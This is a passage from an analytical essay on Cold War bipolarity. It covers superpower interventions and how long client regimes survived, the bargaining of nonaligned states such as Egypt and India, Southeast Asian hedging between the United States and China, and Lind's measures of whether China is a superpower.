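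The blocs differed greatly in Europe. West Europeans could vote their governments out and criticise the United States, while East Europeans lived under one-party rule that Soviet troops twice restored by force. The contrast is less clear in Latin America, where the United States helped to overthrow elected governments and some of the regimes that followed killed many more people than the Soviet army did in Budapest. The state killed most of the roughly 200,000 people who died in Guatemala's civil war of 1960–96. The United States had helped to remove Guatemala's elected government and later trained and armed the forces responsible, though it did not order the killings. After the early 1960s, Hungarians were probably safer from their own government than Guatemalans were from theirs.

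### Who could go their own way

Some allies defied a superpower and got away with it.

| Country | What it did | What it kept | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yugoslavia, 1948 | Rejected Soviet direction | Communist rule | Blockade and threats |
| Hungary, 1956 | Announced that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact | Little party control | Invasion |
| Albania, 1961 | Sided with China against the Soviet Union | Communist rule | Loss of aid and diplomatic ties |
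| France, 1966 | Left NATO's military command and sent American troops home | Membership of the alliance | Protests, but no punishment |
| Czechoslovakia, 1968 | Ended censorship | Membership of the Warsaw Pact | Invasion |
| Romania, 1960s onwards | Ran its own foreign policy and condemned the 1968 invasion | Strict communist rule | Complaints and pressure |

Soviet leaders tolerated an ally's independent foreign policy more readily than a ruling communist party that was losing control at home. Romania bordered the Soviet Union and would have been easy to invade, but its party was firmly in charge and it had no border with a NATO country. Czechoslovakia was loyal in foreign policy, but it bordered West Germany and its reforms might have spread.

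Yugoslavia and Albania were also harder for the Soviet Union to control. Tito had won power largely with his own army, and no Soviet troops were based in his country. American officials aided his communist government instead of trying to overthrow it, because its break with Stalin was useful to them. Albania had no border with any Soviet ally once Yugoslavia had left the bloc.

France under President de Gaulle was still committed to fighting alongside its allies if the Soviet Union attacked, and punishing France might have damaged the rest of NATO. France was also not about to turn communist. The United States had worried more about that possibility between 1947 and 1952, when it secretly helped moderate French parties against a strong Communist Party.

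### Whether other systems were gentler

Great powers policed weaker states long before there were two superpowers. Russia sent an army to crush a Hungarian revolt against Austria in 1849. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes how the United States invaded the Mexican port of Veracruz and occupied the Dominican Republic for eight years, both when there were several great powers. O'Rourke treats America's Cold War interventions in Latin America as part of a policy of regional dominance going back to 1823.

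The United States kept trying to replace foreign governments after the Soviet collapse, in Haiti, Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya. Before Yugoslavia's election in 2000, it promised to lift sanctions if Slobodan Milošević lost power. *Does foreign meddling in elections matter?* (Levin, 2017) estimates that without American help, his opponent would have roughly tied with him in the first round instead of winning outright. *Introducing PEIG 2.0* (Levin, 2025) extended the data to 2014 and found no sign that election interference had become less effective.

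Bipolarity changed which countries attracted the great powers' attention. Because the two rivals competed everywhere, a land reform in Guatemala could become a matter of world politics. But counting overthrown governments understates coercion in earlier periods, when great powers ruled much of the world directly. In 1914, Ethiopia and Liberia were the only independent states in Africa.

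## Whether the rivalry kept dictatorships in power

The rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union probably made dictatorship more common, but it did less to keep individual dictators in office. Governments with Soviet backing lasted unusually long, while dictatorships with American backing lasted about as long as those with no patron.

In this section, "survival" means how long a government lasts. This is separate from the three meanings of "stability" because a state can stay independent while its governments change. A client regime is a government that depends on a foreign patron for money, arms or protection.

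### What a patron could provide

A dictator needs the support of soldiers, officials and local leaders who could otherwise help remove him. Foreign money lets him pay them without raising taxes, and foreign weapons and training help him fight rebels. A foreign patron's spies may warn him of a plot, and the patron may send troops in an emergency.

The rivalry also made it hard for a patron to threaten to cut off a client's aid. Suppose a patron values democratic reform in a client state at 10 points (all the numbers here are invented) and thinks that cutting aid would bring it about half the time, for an average gain of 5. If there is also a 20 percent chance that the client will change sides, and the patron would lose 40 points if it did, the average loss is 8. The patron therefore keeps sending aid, and the dictator knows it will, so he can ignore its demands. If the rival superpower disappears,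 the client can no longer change sides, and the patron can carry out its threat.

Client states could not get as much aid as they wanted in return for concessions, though. Devpolicy's *All geopolitics is local* (2024), a review of research on Cold War aid, describes donors as looking for the cheapest deals and becoming less willing to pay as the price of a concession rises.

Patrons could also profit from the relationship. In *Commercial Imperialism* (2013), Berger, Easterly and colleagues found that countries imported much more from the United States after a CIA intervention, while their exports to the United States did not change. The extra imports came mostly from industries in which American producers were at a disadvantage, which suggests that client governments were buying American goods as a political favour.

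### Mobutu's Zaire

Joseph Mobutu became the army's chief of staff soon after Congo gained independence from Belgium in 1960. With encouragement and money from the CIA, he pushed out a prime minister who had accepted Soviet help. He took full control in a second coup in 1965, renamed the country Zaire, and ruled it until 1997. The United States gave his government more than $1 billion over those years, and France and Belgium also supported him. He used aid and the income from copper mines to reward his followers, and he moved officials around so that none could build their own following.

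Mobutu was not an obedient client. In 1973 he began seizing foreign-owned businesses, and in 1975 he accused the United States of plotting against him and expelled its ambassador. But civil war was breaking out in neighbouring Angola, and the CIA needed Zaire as a route for supplying the opponents of the Soviet-backed side, so the quarrel soon ended.

Mobutu's patrons later saved him from military defeat. In 1977 Zairian exiles invaded the mining province of Shaba from Angola, and his army fought badly. Morocco sent about 1,500 troops in French aircraft. The exiles returned in 1978 and captured the town of Kolwezi, but French paratroopers retook it.

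Erwin Blumenthal, a German banker whom the International Monetary Fund had placed in Zaire's central bank, reported in 1982 that corruption left Mobutu's creditors no prospect of repayment. The Fund and Western governments kept lending. In the late 1980s the United States was still using a Zairian air base to arm rebels in Angola.

This support ended with the Cold War. In April 1990 Mobutu announced that he would allow other parties. The next month his troops killed students at the University of Lubumbashi, and Belgium suspended its aid. The US Congress cut off most American aid later that year. In September 1991 unpaid soldiers looted the capital, Kinshasa.

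Even so, Mobutu held on for more than six years after Congress acted. He bought off some opponents, set others against each other, and kept his best troops paid. He fell only when Rwanda and Uganda backed a rebellion that crossed the country in about seven months. Its leader, Laurent-Désiré Kabila, also ruled as a dictator. Foreign patrons had rescued Mobutu in the 1970s, but the loss of their support was not enough to remove him or make Zaire democratic.

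### Why Soviet clients lasted longer

Mobutu lasted much longer than most American clients. Casey (2020), in *The Durability of Client Regimes*, compared how long all autocratic client regimes from 1946 to 2010 survived. Support from the United States, France or Britain was not associated with survival. Only Soviet support reduced the risk of collapse.

Casey attributes the difference to military coups. In an interview with Democracy Paradox, *Adam Casey on How Military Aid Can Stabilize and Destabilize Foreign Autocrats* (2024), he said that the military never ousted a Soviet-backed regime, whereas coups against American-backed regimes were common. Preventing coups can make a regime last much longer. If a regime has a 5 percent chance each year of falling to a coup and a 5 percent chance of falling in some other way, it will last about ten years on average. Without the risk of a coup, it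 will last about twenty.

Each superpower built up its clients' armed forces on the model of its own. Soviet advisers helped the ruling party to control the army, for example by placing political officers and informers in its units. American advisers wanted armies to be professional and independent of party politics. This approach helps to keep soldiers out of government in a democracy, but in a fragile dictatorship it creates a well-armed organisation with few ties to the ruler.

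South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, understood the danger of a coup better than his American advisers did. He gave senior commands to political allies, set up several overlapping intelligence agencies and built up a paramilitary force, the Civil Guard. The Americans thought he was wasting their aid. In November 1960, American-trained paratroopers tried to overthrow him. Diem telephoned the American embassy, which did not give him the clear support he expected. The Civil Guard held the paratroopers off until loyal troops arrived. He then purged more officers, which made the army angrier, and in 1963 the United States supported the coup that removed him. About half a dozen more changes of regime followed over the next few years.

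The Soviet method had a drawback too. A dictator who promotes officers for loyalty may end up with an army that cannot win a war. Casey told Democracy Paradox that the Soviet Union struggled to build effective forces in Afghanistan and Ethiopia.

There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, it depends on which governments count as Soviet clients. Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana took Soviet aid and advisers, and soldiers overthrew him in 1966, so Casey evidently did not count his government as one. Second, the Soviet Union tended to support communist parties, some of which already had firm control of their armies. Vietnam's communists had built theirs during a war for independence and would probably have been hard to overthrow even without Soviet advice.

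### Short-lived dictators and lasting dictatorship

A country can have a dictatorship for decades even if no dictator lasts long. Three military governments in a row that each last eight years make 24 years without democracy. Casey thinks Guatemala, with its series of juntas, was more typical of American clients than Saudi Arabia, where the same family has ruled throughout.

His finding is therefore compatible with evidence that superpower interventions harmed democracy. In *Superpower Interventions and their Consequences for Democracy* (2008), Easterly, Satyanath and Berger found that American and Soviet interventions during the Cold War each reduced a country's level of democracy by about 33 percent. They tried to correct for the fact that superpowers often intervene in countries whose democracy is already in trouble.

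A later version of the research, *Do superpower interventions have short and long term consequences for democracy* (Berger, Corvalan and colleagues, 2013), was more cautious about the Soviet Union. American interventions to prop up a leader were associated with significant declines in democracy. The estimate for Soviet interventions was about as large but less reliable. In both cases the harm faded once the intervention ended, so most of the damage came from long interventions.

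*Democracy, Development, and the International System* (Boix 2011) offers an explanation of why a democratic superpower would support dictators. In a poor, divided country, free elections may lead to a revolution, and a revolutionary government may join the rival superpower. A democratic patron therefore prefers a friendly dictator. In a richer country with a large middle class, democracy is more likely to last, so the patron can encourage it with less risk.

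US policy toward South Korea changed before the Cold War ended. In 1979–80 the United States feared a revolution like Iran's and preferred to keep the military in charge. By 1987 South Korea had become much richer, and the United States strongly supported its transition to democracy.

Boix tested the theory with data on sovereign states from 1820 to 2000. Richer countries are usually more democratic, and he asked whether this link depended on how the great powers were aligned. The last column below, calculated from his estimates, shows the short-run change in a 0-to-1 democracy index when a country's income per person doubles.

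| How the great powers lined up | Years | Change when income doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian powers dominated | Up to 1848 | −0.02 |
| Alliances mixed democracies and dictatorships | 1849–1917 | +0.06 |
| Alliances divided along political lines | 1933–1990 | +0.07 |
| All the great powers were democratic | 1918–32 and 1991–2000 | +0.12 |

Economic growth promoted democracy less during the Cold War than after it. Between 1849 and 1917, when there were several great powers, the effect was no larger than during the Cold War, so the weaker Cold War effect is not clear evidence against having two. Boix also groups the Cold War with the 1930s, which also had several great powers. His results are mostly about whether great powers are democratic and whether their alliances follow ideology.

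He also found that the division of the world into two camps affected dictatorships more than democracies. Of the 53 countries that were democratic in 1960, 45 were still democratic in 1990, while 54 of the 70 that were not democratic in 1960 were still under authoritarian rule. An alliance with the Soviet Union made a transition to democracy less likely. Democracies allied with the United States were less likely than others to break down, except during the Cold War.

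### Reforms that the rivalry encouraged

Competition with communism also gave governments reasons to treat people better. China's communists had won support by promising land to peasants, and North Korea redistributed land in 1946. American officials wanted their allies to counter this appeal. With American money and advice, Taiwan's government cut farm rents in 1949 from about half the harvest or more to 37.5 percent. In 1953 it bought land from landlords and sold it to tenants. In South Korea, the American military government sold land that had belonged to Japanese owners, and a later Korean law limited most holdings to about three hectares.

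These reforms made many farmers better off, but they also helped two authoritarian governments survive, because farmers who owned land had less reason to support a revolution. American support for land reform was also inconsistent. The United States helped overthrow Árbenz in Guatemala a year after Taiwan's land sales began.

In the United States, the rivalry made racial segregation a diplomatic problem. The Justice Department told the Supreme Court in 1952 that racial discrimination "furnishes grist for the Communist propaganda mills". Two years later the Court ruled against segregated schools. Black Americans had been fighting segregation since long before the Cold War, so the rivalry was at most an extra reason for the government to listen. The government also used the rivalry as an excuse to punish some of them. The State Department took away the passport of the singer and activist Paul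 Robeson in 1950, partly because he criticised American racism while abroad.

The rivalry most clearly benefited democracy in Western Europe. Through the Marshall Plan, the United States gave about $13 billion from 1948 to 1952, most of it to democracies. A democracy could receive generous aid, especially if the country was rich enough for democracy to look safe.

### What changed after 1989

Boix counts 30 to 40 percent of countries as democratic from 1960 to 1990, and almost two-thirds by the end of the century. The loss of patrons is one possible reason for the increase, but many dictatorships were also going bankrupt, and democratic ideas were spreading between countries.

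Democracy had started to spread before the Cold War ended. Portugal, Greece and Spain became democracies in the 1970s, and Argentina, Brazil, the Philippines and South Korea followed in the 1980s. The end of the Cold War cannot have caused these transitions, though it may have made later ones easier.

In Africa, the timing fits the argument about threats to cut aid. Dunning (2004), in *Conditioning the Effects of Aid*, reanalysed data on sub-Saharan countries from 1975 to 1997. An earlier study had found that aid had a small positive effect on democracy over the whole period. Dunning found this effect only from 1987 onwards, as the Soviet Union was withdrawing from Africa, and argued that Western donors could now make believable demands for reform. But African governments were also deep in debt by then, and their greater need for money could also help explain why the effect of aid changed.

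Mkandawire (2010) lists three things that made African governments dependent on donors. Their export prices had fallen relative to import prices, which led to debt. Private lenders had stopped lending after Mexico's debt crisis in the early 1980s. The end of the Cold War meant that African governments could no longer play one donor off against another. The first two had nothing to do with the superpowers. Mkandawire also points out that donors used their power to impose economic policies, which left newly elected governments with fewer choices to offer voters.

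The way donors gave aid mattered too. In *Did aid promote democracy* (2015), Jablonski and his co-authors looked separately at technical assistance, which donors supervise more closely than other aid. They argue that closer supervision left African rulers with less money to pay supporters, forcing those rulers to concede political rights to their opponents. If they are right, a dictator can lose much of the benefit of patronage even when aid continues.

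Comparing individual countries helps to separate the loss of a patron from economic crisis.

| Country | Foreign support around 1990 | Economy | What happened to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benin | France gave aid but pressed for reform | State could not pay salaries | Lost an election in 1991 |
| Zambia | Not a client of either superpower | Heavy debts | Lost an election in 1991 |
| Zaire | Western patrons cut most aid | Collapsing | Survived until 1997 |
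| Afghanistan | Soviet aid ended at the start of 1992 | Ruined by war | Fell to rebels in April 1992 |
| Cuba | Soviet aid ended | Shrank by about a third | Survived |
| Egypt | American aid continued | In debt until creditors forgave much of it | Survived |

Zambia shows that a government could fall without losing a superpower patron. Benin's crisis began at home, when students, teachers and civil servants protested because the state had stopped paying them. Ideas also spread between countries. After Benin held a national conference in February 1990 to agree on a new political system, opposition groups in Togo, Zaire and several other countries soon demanded conferences of their own.

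Losing a patron was most decisive in Afghanistan. The government survived for three years after Soviet troops left in 1989, but only because the Soviet Union kept sending weapons, fuel and money. Once the government had no more aid to hand out, it lost the support of an important militia and fell within months. Cuba's government also lost its patron but survived a severe economic crisis. Its leaders had come to power through their own revolution and firmly controlled the army and police. North Korea's government also survived, despite a famine in the 1990s.

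Strategic patronage continued after the Cold War, as Egypt shows. In *Aid Is Not Oil* (2015), Bermeo examined aid and political change from 1973 to 2010. On average, aid was associated with a lower chance of democratic change only during the Cold War. But dictatorships of particular strategic importance could still use aid to resist change afterwards. A patron may fear losing a useful client to revolution or chaos even when the client has no rival superpower to join.

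Gunitsky (2014), in *From Shocks to Waves*, argues that sudden shifts in power among the leading states cause waves of regime change. The winners can impose their system on other countries, take over the losers' clients, and attract imitators because their system appears to work better. His statistical tests linked such shifts to waves of democracy, fascism and communism in the twentieth century, even after he allowed for domestic conditions and the influence of neighbouring countries. If he is right, the same shift in power helped cause both the loss of Soviet patronage and the appeal of democracy after 1989. But there have been only a few such shifts, and two of them came with world wars that changed much else. Gunitsky has also found that democratic waves tend to be at least partly reversed, because some countries adopt democracy in the excitement without the conditions to sustain it.

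Toft (2025), in *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity*, applies similar reasoning to the present and expects China's rise to bring a wave of regime changes away from democracy. Toft dates the return of a two-power world to the late 2010s and expects the effects to appear over about a decade. But by many measures democracy had stopped spreading by the mid-2000s, when the United States was still the only great power, so the timing does not fit easily.

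## What third states gained and risked by staying nonaligned

Some governments refused to become clients of either superpower and took help from both. India, Egypt and Yugoslavia got aid, weapons and a good deal of freedom this way. Laos and Cambodia tried something similar and became battlefields, largely because stronger states could coerce them more easily.

In this section, "stability" means the survival of states, including how much independence they keep.

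### From Bandung to Belgrade

In April 1955, 29 Asian and African governments met in Bandung, Indonesia. Their countries held more than half of the world's people, and many had only recently become independent. They agreed about colonialism much more than about the Cold War. Turkey, Pakistan and the Philippines were American allies, while China and North Vietnam were communist. In their final statement, the governments accepted collective defense but asked countries not to use it to serve the interests of the big powers.

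The Non-Aligned Movement began in Belgrade in September 1961 with 25 member states. Its rules excluded countries that had joined alliances because of the great powers' quarrels, but the members applied them loosely. Cuba, for example, was a founding member even though the Soviet Union was arming it. The movement now has 120 members, but it has never had an army or a permanent secretariat, so its members have mostly had to bargain with the great powers one by one.

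A neutral state, such as Switzerland, stays out of wars, often because of a legal commitment. A nonaligned state joins neither bloc, but it may take sides in a dispute or fight a war of its own, as India did against Pakistan. Hedging means keeping ties with both sides to limit the risk of relying on either. *Southeast Asia’s Relations with the United States and China* quotes the political scientist Evelyn Goh, who describes hedging as a middle position that avoids choosing one side "at the obvious expense of another". A hedging state can have a defence treaty with one of the powers, as Thailand has with the United States.

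### Why a second bidder helps

This example uses invented numbers to show what a state can gain when more than one patron wants its alignment. Each number is the most that a patron would pay for it.

| Who is bidding | What the state can get |
|---|---|
| One patron, at 10 | Almost nothing |
| Two patrons, at 10 and 7 | About 7 |
| Three patrons, at 10, 9 and 7 | About 9 |
| Two patrons, at 10 and 7, but the first can use force at a cost of 1 | About 1 at most |

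A single patron has no reason to offer a weak state much, because the state has no other patron to turn to. With two patrons, the keener one has to beat the other's best offer of 7. A third patron willing to offer 9 raises the winning offer again, but by less than the second did. So a weak state may lose much more when two powers become one than it gains when two become three.

The last row assumes the rival would not interfere. If the rival might protect the state, force becomes harder to use and the price goes back up. But competition can also make a patron more willing to use force, because it fears losing the state to the rival.

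A state that commits permanently to one superpower ends the competition for its support. Nonaligned governments instead made limited deals with both, taking a dam from one and wheat from the other. Each deal was worth less to the patron than a permanent commitment, but the government could make another one the next year.

### How it worked in practice

Egypt under President Gamal Abdel Nasser was an early example of a nonaligned state seeking help from both blocs. In September 1955 Nasser announced that he was buying Soviet-bloc weapons through Czechoslovakia. Three months later, the United States and Britain offered $70 million towards a dam on the Nile at Aswan, and the World Bank was ready to lend another $200 million. Nasser held out for better terms and recognised communist China. In July 1956 the United States withdrew its offer, partly because of opposition in Congress and doubts that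 Egypt could pay its share. Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal a week later, which led to the Suez crisis that autumn.

The Soviet Union agreed in 1958 to lend money for the dam, and by the early 1960s Egypt was also receiving large amounts of American wheat. Nasser got his dam, but he had overestimated how much the Americans wanted him as an ally. After Israel defeated Egypt in 1967, he needed Soviet weapons so badly that he accepted thousands of Soviet military personnel in the country. His successor, Anwar Sadat, sent most of them home in 1972 and then moved towards the United States.

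India was better placed because it was so large. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union, West Germany and Britain each helped it build a big steel plant, and the United States sent food. Nonalignment did not stop China from attacking India in 1962, but the United States and Britain quickly sent weapons, and the Soviet Union went ahead with a sale of fighter aircraft.

India's bargaining power was weakest when it had no alternative supplier. During the droughts of 1965–67, President Johnson released American wheat in small batches to press India to change its farm policy and tone down its criticism of the Vietnam War. The Soviet Union had itself bought Western grain in 1963 and could not easily replace American supplies. In 1971, with the United States supporting Pakistan and courting China, India signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union a few months before going to war with Pakistan.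 The treaty weakened India's claim to be nonaligned, but India gave the Soviet Union no bases.

Yugoslavia received more than $1 billion in American aid in the decade after its break with Stalin. After Khrushchev came to Belgrade in 1955 to repair relations, Tito could seek Soviet credits as well. Being able to seek aid from both sides helped him stay independent, and so did the risks of invading Yugoslavia. Many of his soldiers had fought the Germans as guerrillas, and Soviet leaders could not be sure that the Americans would stay out of a war.

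Finland had much less freedom to set its own policy. It had fought the Soviet Union twice between 1939 and 1944 and lost about a tenth of its territory. It turned down Marshall Plan aid in 1947, and the next year it signed a treaty promising to resist any attack by Germany or Germany's allies on the Soviet Union through Finland. In 1958 the Soviet Union recalled its ambassador and froze trade talks until a coalition it disliked resigned. In 1961 the Soviets demanded military consultations, and the main challenger to President Urho Kekkonen withdrew from the coming election. Finland gave up part of its independence to keep competitive elections, a market economy and its own army.

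In 1962, fourteen governments, including both superpowers, signed a formal agreement on the neutrality of Laos, but it failed. North Vietnam kept troops there to supply its war in South Vietnam, and the United States dropped more than 2 million tons of bombs on the country. Cambodia's ruler, Prince Sihanouk, tried to stay out of the same war by letting Vietnamese communists use the border areas. His prime minister overthrew him in 1970, and civil war followed.

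Afghanistan first benefited from nonalignment and later became a battlefield. In the 1960s Soviet engineers built a road tunnel through the Hindu Kush mountains, and the United States paid for a highway from Kabul to Kandahar. Afghan communists seized power in 1978 and soon faced revolts. The Soviet army invaded in 1979, and the road through the tunnel became its main supply route.

### What made the difference

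Egypt benefited from its distance from both superpowers, and India's size made it almost impossible to occupy. Finland and Yugoslavia also survived, though they were small and close to Soviet power. They could have inflicted heavy losses on an invader, partly because most of their people would have fought on the same side. In Laos, royalists, neutralists and communists had separate armies and different foreign patrons, so each faction could invite outsiders in. Domestic unity therefore seems to have mattered most for small states near a great power. These are only a handful of cases, though, and Laos also bordered the war in Vietnam.

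The superpowers became more tolerant of nonalignment, which many people then called neutralism. In 1956 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, called neutrality "immoral" except in very unusual circumstances, but six years later the United States signed the agreement on a neutral Laos. Waltz saw this tolerance as a sign of the superpowers' strength. He reasoned that if they could absorb China's changes of side, they could safely let weaker states go their own way.

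Nonaligned countries could bargain for large amounts of aid only if the superpowers put a high value on alignment, and by Waltz's reasoning the superpowers should not have. Some of the aid was probably a product of the overreaction he expected from two rivals. Calmer superpowers might leave weak states alone more often, but they would also give them less aid.

### Southeast Asia between Washington and Beijing

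Most Southeast Asian governments still say they will not choose between the United States and China. When the leaders of ASEAN, the region's 11-member association, met in October 2025, they accepted American market access and security cooperation while deepening economic ties with China, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Friends to All* (2025). Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said in July 2026 that neither power was forcing ASEAN to choose (AsiaOne, *US, China not forcing Asean to choose sides*, 2026), though he has good reason to say so in public whether or not it is entirely true.

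Foreign Affairs' *Asia Has No Hegemon* attributes this freedom to the presence of two powers, because most Asian countries can "swim between them". Vietnam has profited from the rivalry by acting as a go-between for American and Chinese trade. But the article cites signs that nonaligned countries are drifting towards China.

Opinion in Southeast Asia is still strongly against choosing between the United States and China. *The State of Southeast Asia* (Lin, Martinus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,008 officials, academics, business people and others early in 2026. Only 6.3 percent thought ASEAN had to pick one of the two powers, almost the same as a year before. Forced to choose, 52 percent picked China and 48 percent the United States. The United States had led by about the same margin in 2025 and by far more in 2023, when 61 percent picked it, so these answers are a poor guide to any lasting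 alignment.

Governments' actions may matter more than people's survey answers. Khong Yuen Fong and Joseph Liow, two scholars in Singapore, used 20 indicators in *Southeast Asia Is Starting to Choose* to measure how governments align, including trade, military exercises and votes at the United Nations. A score of 0 means full alignment with China, 100 means full alignment with the United States, and 45 to 55 counts as hedging. The table shows their scores beside the answers to the forced-choice question.

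| Country | Score, 1995–2009 | Score, 2010–24 | Would choose China, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 62 | 58 | 23% |
| Malaysia | 49 | 46 | 68% |
| Singapore | 50 | 45 | 66% |
| Vietnam | 41 | 45 | 41% |
| Indonesia | 56 | 43 | 80% |
| Thailand | 49 | 41 | 55% |
| Cambodia | 42 | 34 | 39% |
| Laos | 33 | 25 | 50% |
| Myanmar | 24 | 23 | 39% |

Every country except Vietnam moved towards China. Indonesia moved furthest, and Khong and Liow think it may be "sleepwalking" into alignment through many small decisions. Yet most respondents in Cambodia and Myanmar, whose governments are among the closest to China, would choose the United States. Those governments may depend on Chinese support that many others in the two countries do not welcome.

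The way the index is calculated probably exaggerates the drift. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Anatomy of Choice Alignment Index (AOCAI) Description* (2025) explains that most indicators divide a country's dealings with the United States by its dealings with both powers. If a country imports $50 billion of goods from each, and its imports from China then triple, its score for imports falls from 50 to 25, even though it still buys as much from the United States. China's economy grew so much over these years that almost any country's score would have fallen. The index also leaves out ties with American allies such as Japan, and the data stop in 2024.

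### Pressure instead of bids

Since 2025, the United States has relied more on tariffs than on offers of help. Malaysia faced a tariff of 24 percent, then 25 percent, before it was cut to 19 percent. It signed a trade agreement in October 2025. An aim of the agreement, whose text is published by The American Presidency Project, is "increased alignment on national and regional economic security matters". According to AECVCCI's *Washington’s trade deal traps Malaysia and endangers its China relationship* (2025), the United States can end the deal and restore higher tariffs if Malaysia signs an agreement with another country that endangers "essential U.S. interests".

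Malaysian critics called the country's trade pact with the United States a surrender. The trade minister replied that Malaysia had to discuss such matters with the United States but would act only "if necessary", according to The Nation's *Malaysia defends US trade pact dubbed ‘act of surrender’ amid sovereignty concerns*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected other countries in the region to face pressure to sign similar deals so that their exporters would not be at a disadvantage.

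This looks like the last row of the bargaining example. A patron that can hurt a state with little harm to itself does not have to outbid anyone, and it can offer to lift a penalty it imposed. Malaysia has resisted mainly by delaying. It had still not ratified the agreement in July 2026, when its government promised to consult members of parliament first, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026).

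By then the US Supreme Court had struck down many of the tariffs, and Free Malaysia Today's *Trump administration set to unveil new tariffs after excess industrial capacity probe* (2026) describes plans to replace some of them. Free Malaysia Today's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari* (2026) reports that the Malaysian minister warned in December that the rate could reach 28 percent and asked the United States to consider Malaysia's commitments. If concessions do not secure a predictable tariff, other governments have less reason to make them.

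China puts pressure on the region too, partly through its exports. ASEAN now takes 18 percent of China's goods exports, while the United States takes 11 percent. ChinaFile's *ASEAN's U.S.-China Balancing Act Is Getting Much Harder* (2026) reports that surplus Chinese steel, electronics and other goods have been going there instead of to the United States. Respondents who expected better relations with China told Lin and colleagues that interference in their countries' domestic affairs was most likely to change their minds.

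Larger countries can more easily refuse to choose a side. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023) quotes Brazil's finance minister as saying his country was "too big to be choosing partners". Smaller countries can look for a third partner, and Southeast Asian respondents most often named the European Union (38 percent) and Japan (34 percent) as the one they would prefer. Both can offer trade and investment, which could help a country facing tariffs, but neither could replace American military protection against a Chinese fleet.

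## Whether the United States and China form a two-power system

By broad measures of economic and military strength, the United States and China are the only two great powers, although the United States is well ahead in global military reach and in most advanced technology. Both countries also lead everyone else in AI, but the gap between them is wider there. China has roughly a seventh of America's compute, although its best models are much closer to the best American ones.

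In this section, "bipolar" means power bipolarity, and "stability" means durability.

### Lind's method

Lind starts from a list of the great powers of 1820 to 1990 on which historians and political scientists largely agree, rather than from a definition of power, and asks how strong those countries were. For each decade, she divides each great power's score on a measure, such as GDP, by the score of the leading state, Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States afterwards. If the leader's GDP is 100 and another great power's is 30, the result is 30 percent. She calls the middle half of all these percentages the normal range.

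She then checks whether each measure separates great powers from other countries. GDP does, as do military spending, the number of military personnel, and GDP multiplied by GDP per person, which reflects both size and wealth. GDP per person alone does not, because many small, rich countries score as high as great powers.

| Share of the leading state's score | Normal range | Median | Soviet Union at its peak | China, 2023 |
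|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 17–45% | 27% | 44% | 130% |
| GDP × GDP per person | 8–28% | 15% | 16% | 36% |
| Military spending | 23–105% | 48% | 100% | 32% |

China also has about one and a half times as many military personnel as the United States, which is normal for a great power. Lind concludes that China is both a great power and a superpower. She repeated the argument in *The Multipolar Mirage* (2025), which gives the Soviet scores for the last two rows of the table. Her 2024 article puts peak Soviet GDP at 44 percent of America's in one place and 37 percent in another. The higher figure is probably right, because 37 percent is also her figure for Soviet GDP per person, and multiplying the two gives the 16 percent in the table.

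China falls short of the Soviet Union only in military spending. But the Soviet Union spent 12 to 14 percent of its GDP on defence, while China spends about 2 percent. If China spent a little over 6 percent, it would match current US spending. The official figures also understate what China gets for its money, because soldiers' wages and many other costs are lower there. Adjusting for this would add well over $100 billion to China's total.

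No third country passes on every measure.

| Country | Economy | Military spending (threshold 23%) | Military personnel (threshold 88%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Passes | 5% | 18% |
| Germany | Passes | 7% | 14% |
| India | Passes on GDP, but scores 6% on the combined measure | 8–10% | Passes |
| Russia | At the low end of the range on the combined measure | Below | Below |

Japan and Germany could become great powers by arming heavily, but Lind thinks this is unlikely. She thinks bipolarity is most likely to end through India's growth, though India would also have to spend much more on its armed forces. This could happen fairly soon, since other countries have risen quickly. China scored only 2 percent on the combined measure in 1990 and passed the 8 percent threshold twelve years later, and Japan went from 6 to 21 percent in the 1960s.

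Lind adds that a great power would have defeated Ukraine, so Russia is not one. This is a poor test, because the United States failed to defeat North Vietnam and the Soviet Union failed in Afghanistan when both were superpowers.

### How much weight the thresholds can bear

Lind's normal range excludes the lowest quarter of scores in the data, even though those scores belong to countries on the agreed list of great powers. If the four measures were independent, only about 32 percent of real great powers would pass all four. The true share must be higher because strong countries tend to do well on several measures at once, but the method will still miss some great powers. It therefore gives stronger evidence that China is a great power than that Russia is not.

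The Cold War is also an awkward case for Lind. The agreed list has six great powers for 1950 to 1990: the United States, the Soviet Union, China, Britain, France and Germany. She calls the period bipolar anyway, and she acknowledges that scholars agree less about the years after 1950. But the scores of China, Britain, France and Germany helped set her thresholds and probably lowered some of them.

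The biggest problem is how to compare the two economies. Lind uses data from the economist Angus Maddison, adjusted for purchasing power, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries. By that measure, China's economy is larger than America's. In Dartmouth's *How Undergraduate Research Reframed the U.S.–China Power Balance* (2025), the political scientist Stephen Brooks objects that this adjustment is meant for comparing living standards, not power. At market exchange rates, China's economy is about two-thirds the size of America's. Brooks and his co-author Ben Vagle think official Chinese statistics are inflated and the true figure is slightly less than half.

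China pays its soldiers and shipyard workers in its own currency, so purchasing power parity is a better guide than market exchange rates to how large a navy it can build at home. Market rates are more useful for estimating what it can buy or finance abroad.

Lind replies that China is so far above the threshold that it would be a great power even if its GDP were much smaller than reported. This is true for GDP alone, since a GDP half the size of America's would still be above the normal range. But the combined measure also includes GDP per person, so any overstatement of GDP counts twice, and Lind's reply doesn't hold.

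| China's GDP as a share of America's | Combined measure | Compared with the normal range of 8–28% |
|---|---|---|
| 130% (purchasing power) | 36% | Above |
| 67% (market rates) | About 11% | Inside, but below the median |
| Just under 50% (market rates, corrected) | Just under 6% | Below |

The last two rows are a rough calculation, not published results, and assume that China has a little over four times as many people as the United States. They also understate China's relative position, because Lind's thresholds come from purchasing-power data, and market exchange rates would have lowered the scores of the poorer great powers of the past as well. Still, China's advantage over the Soviet Union on this measure depends heavily on which prices one uses.

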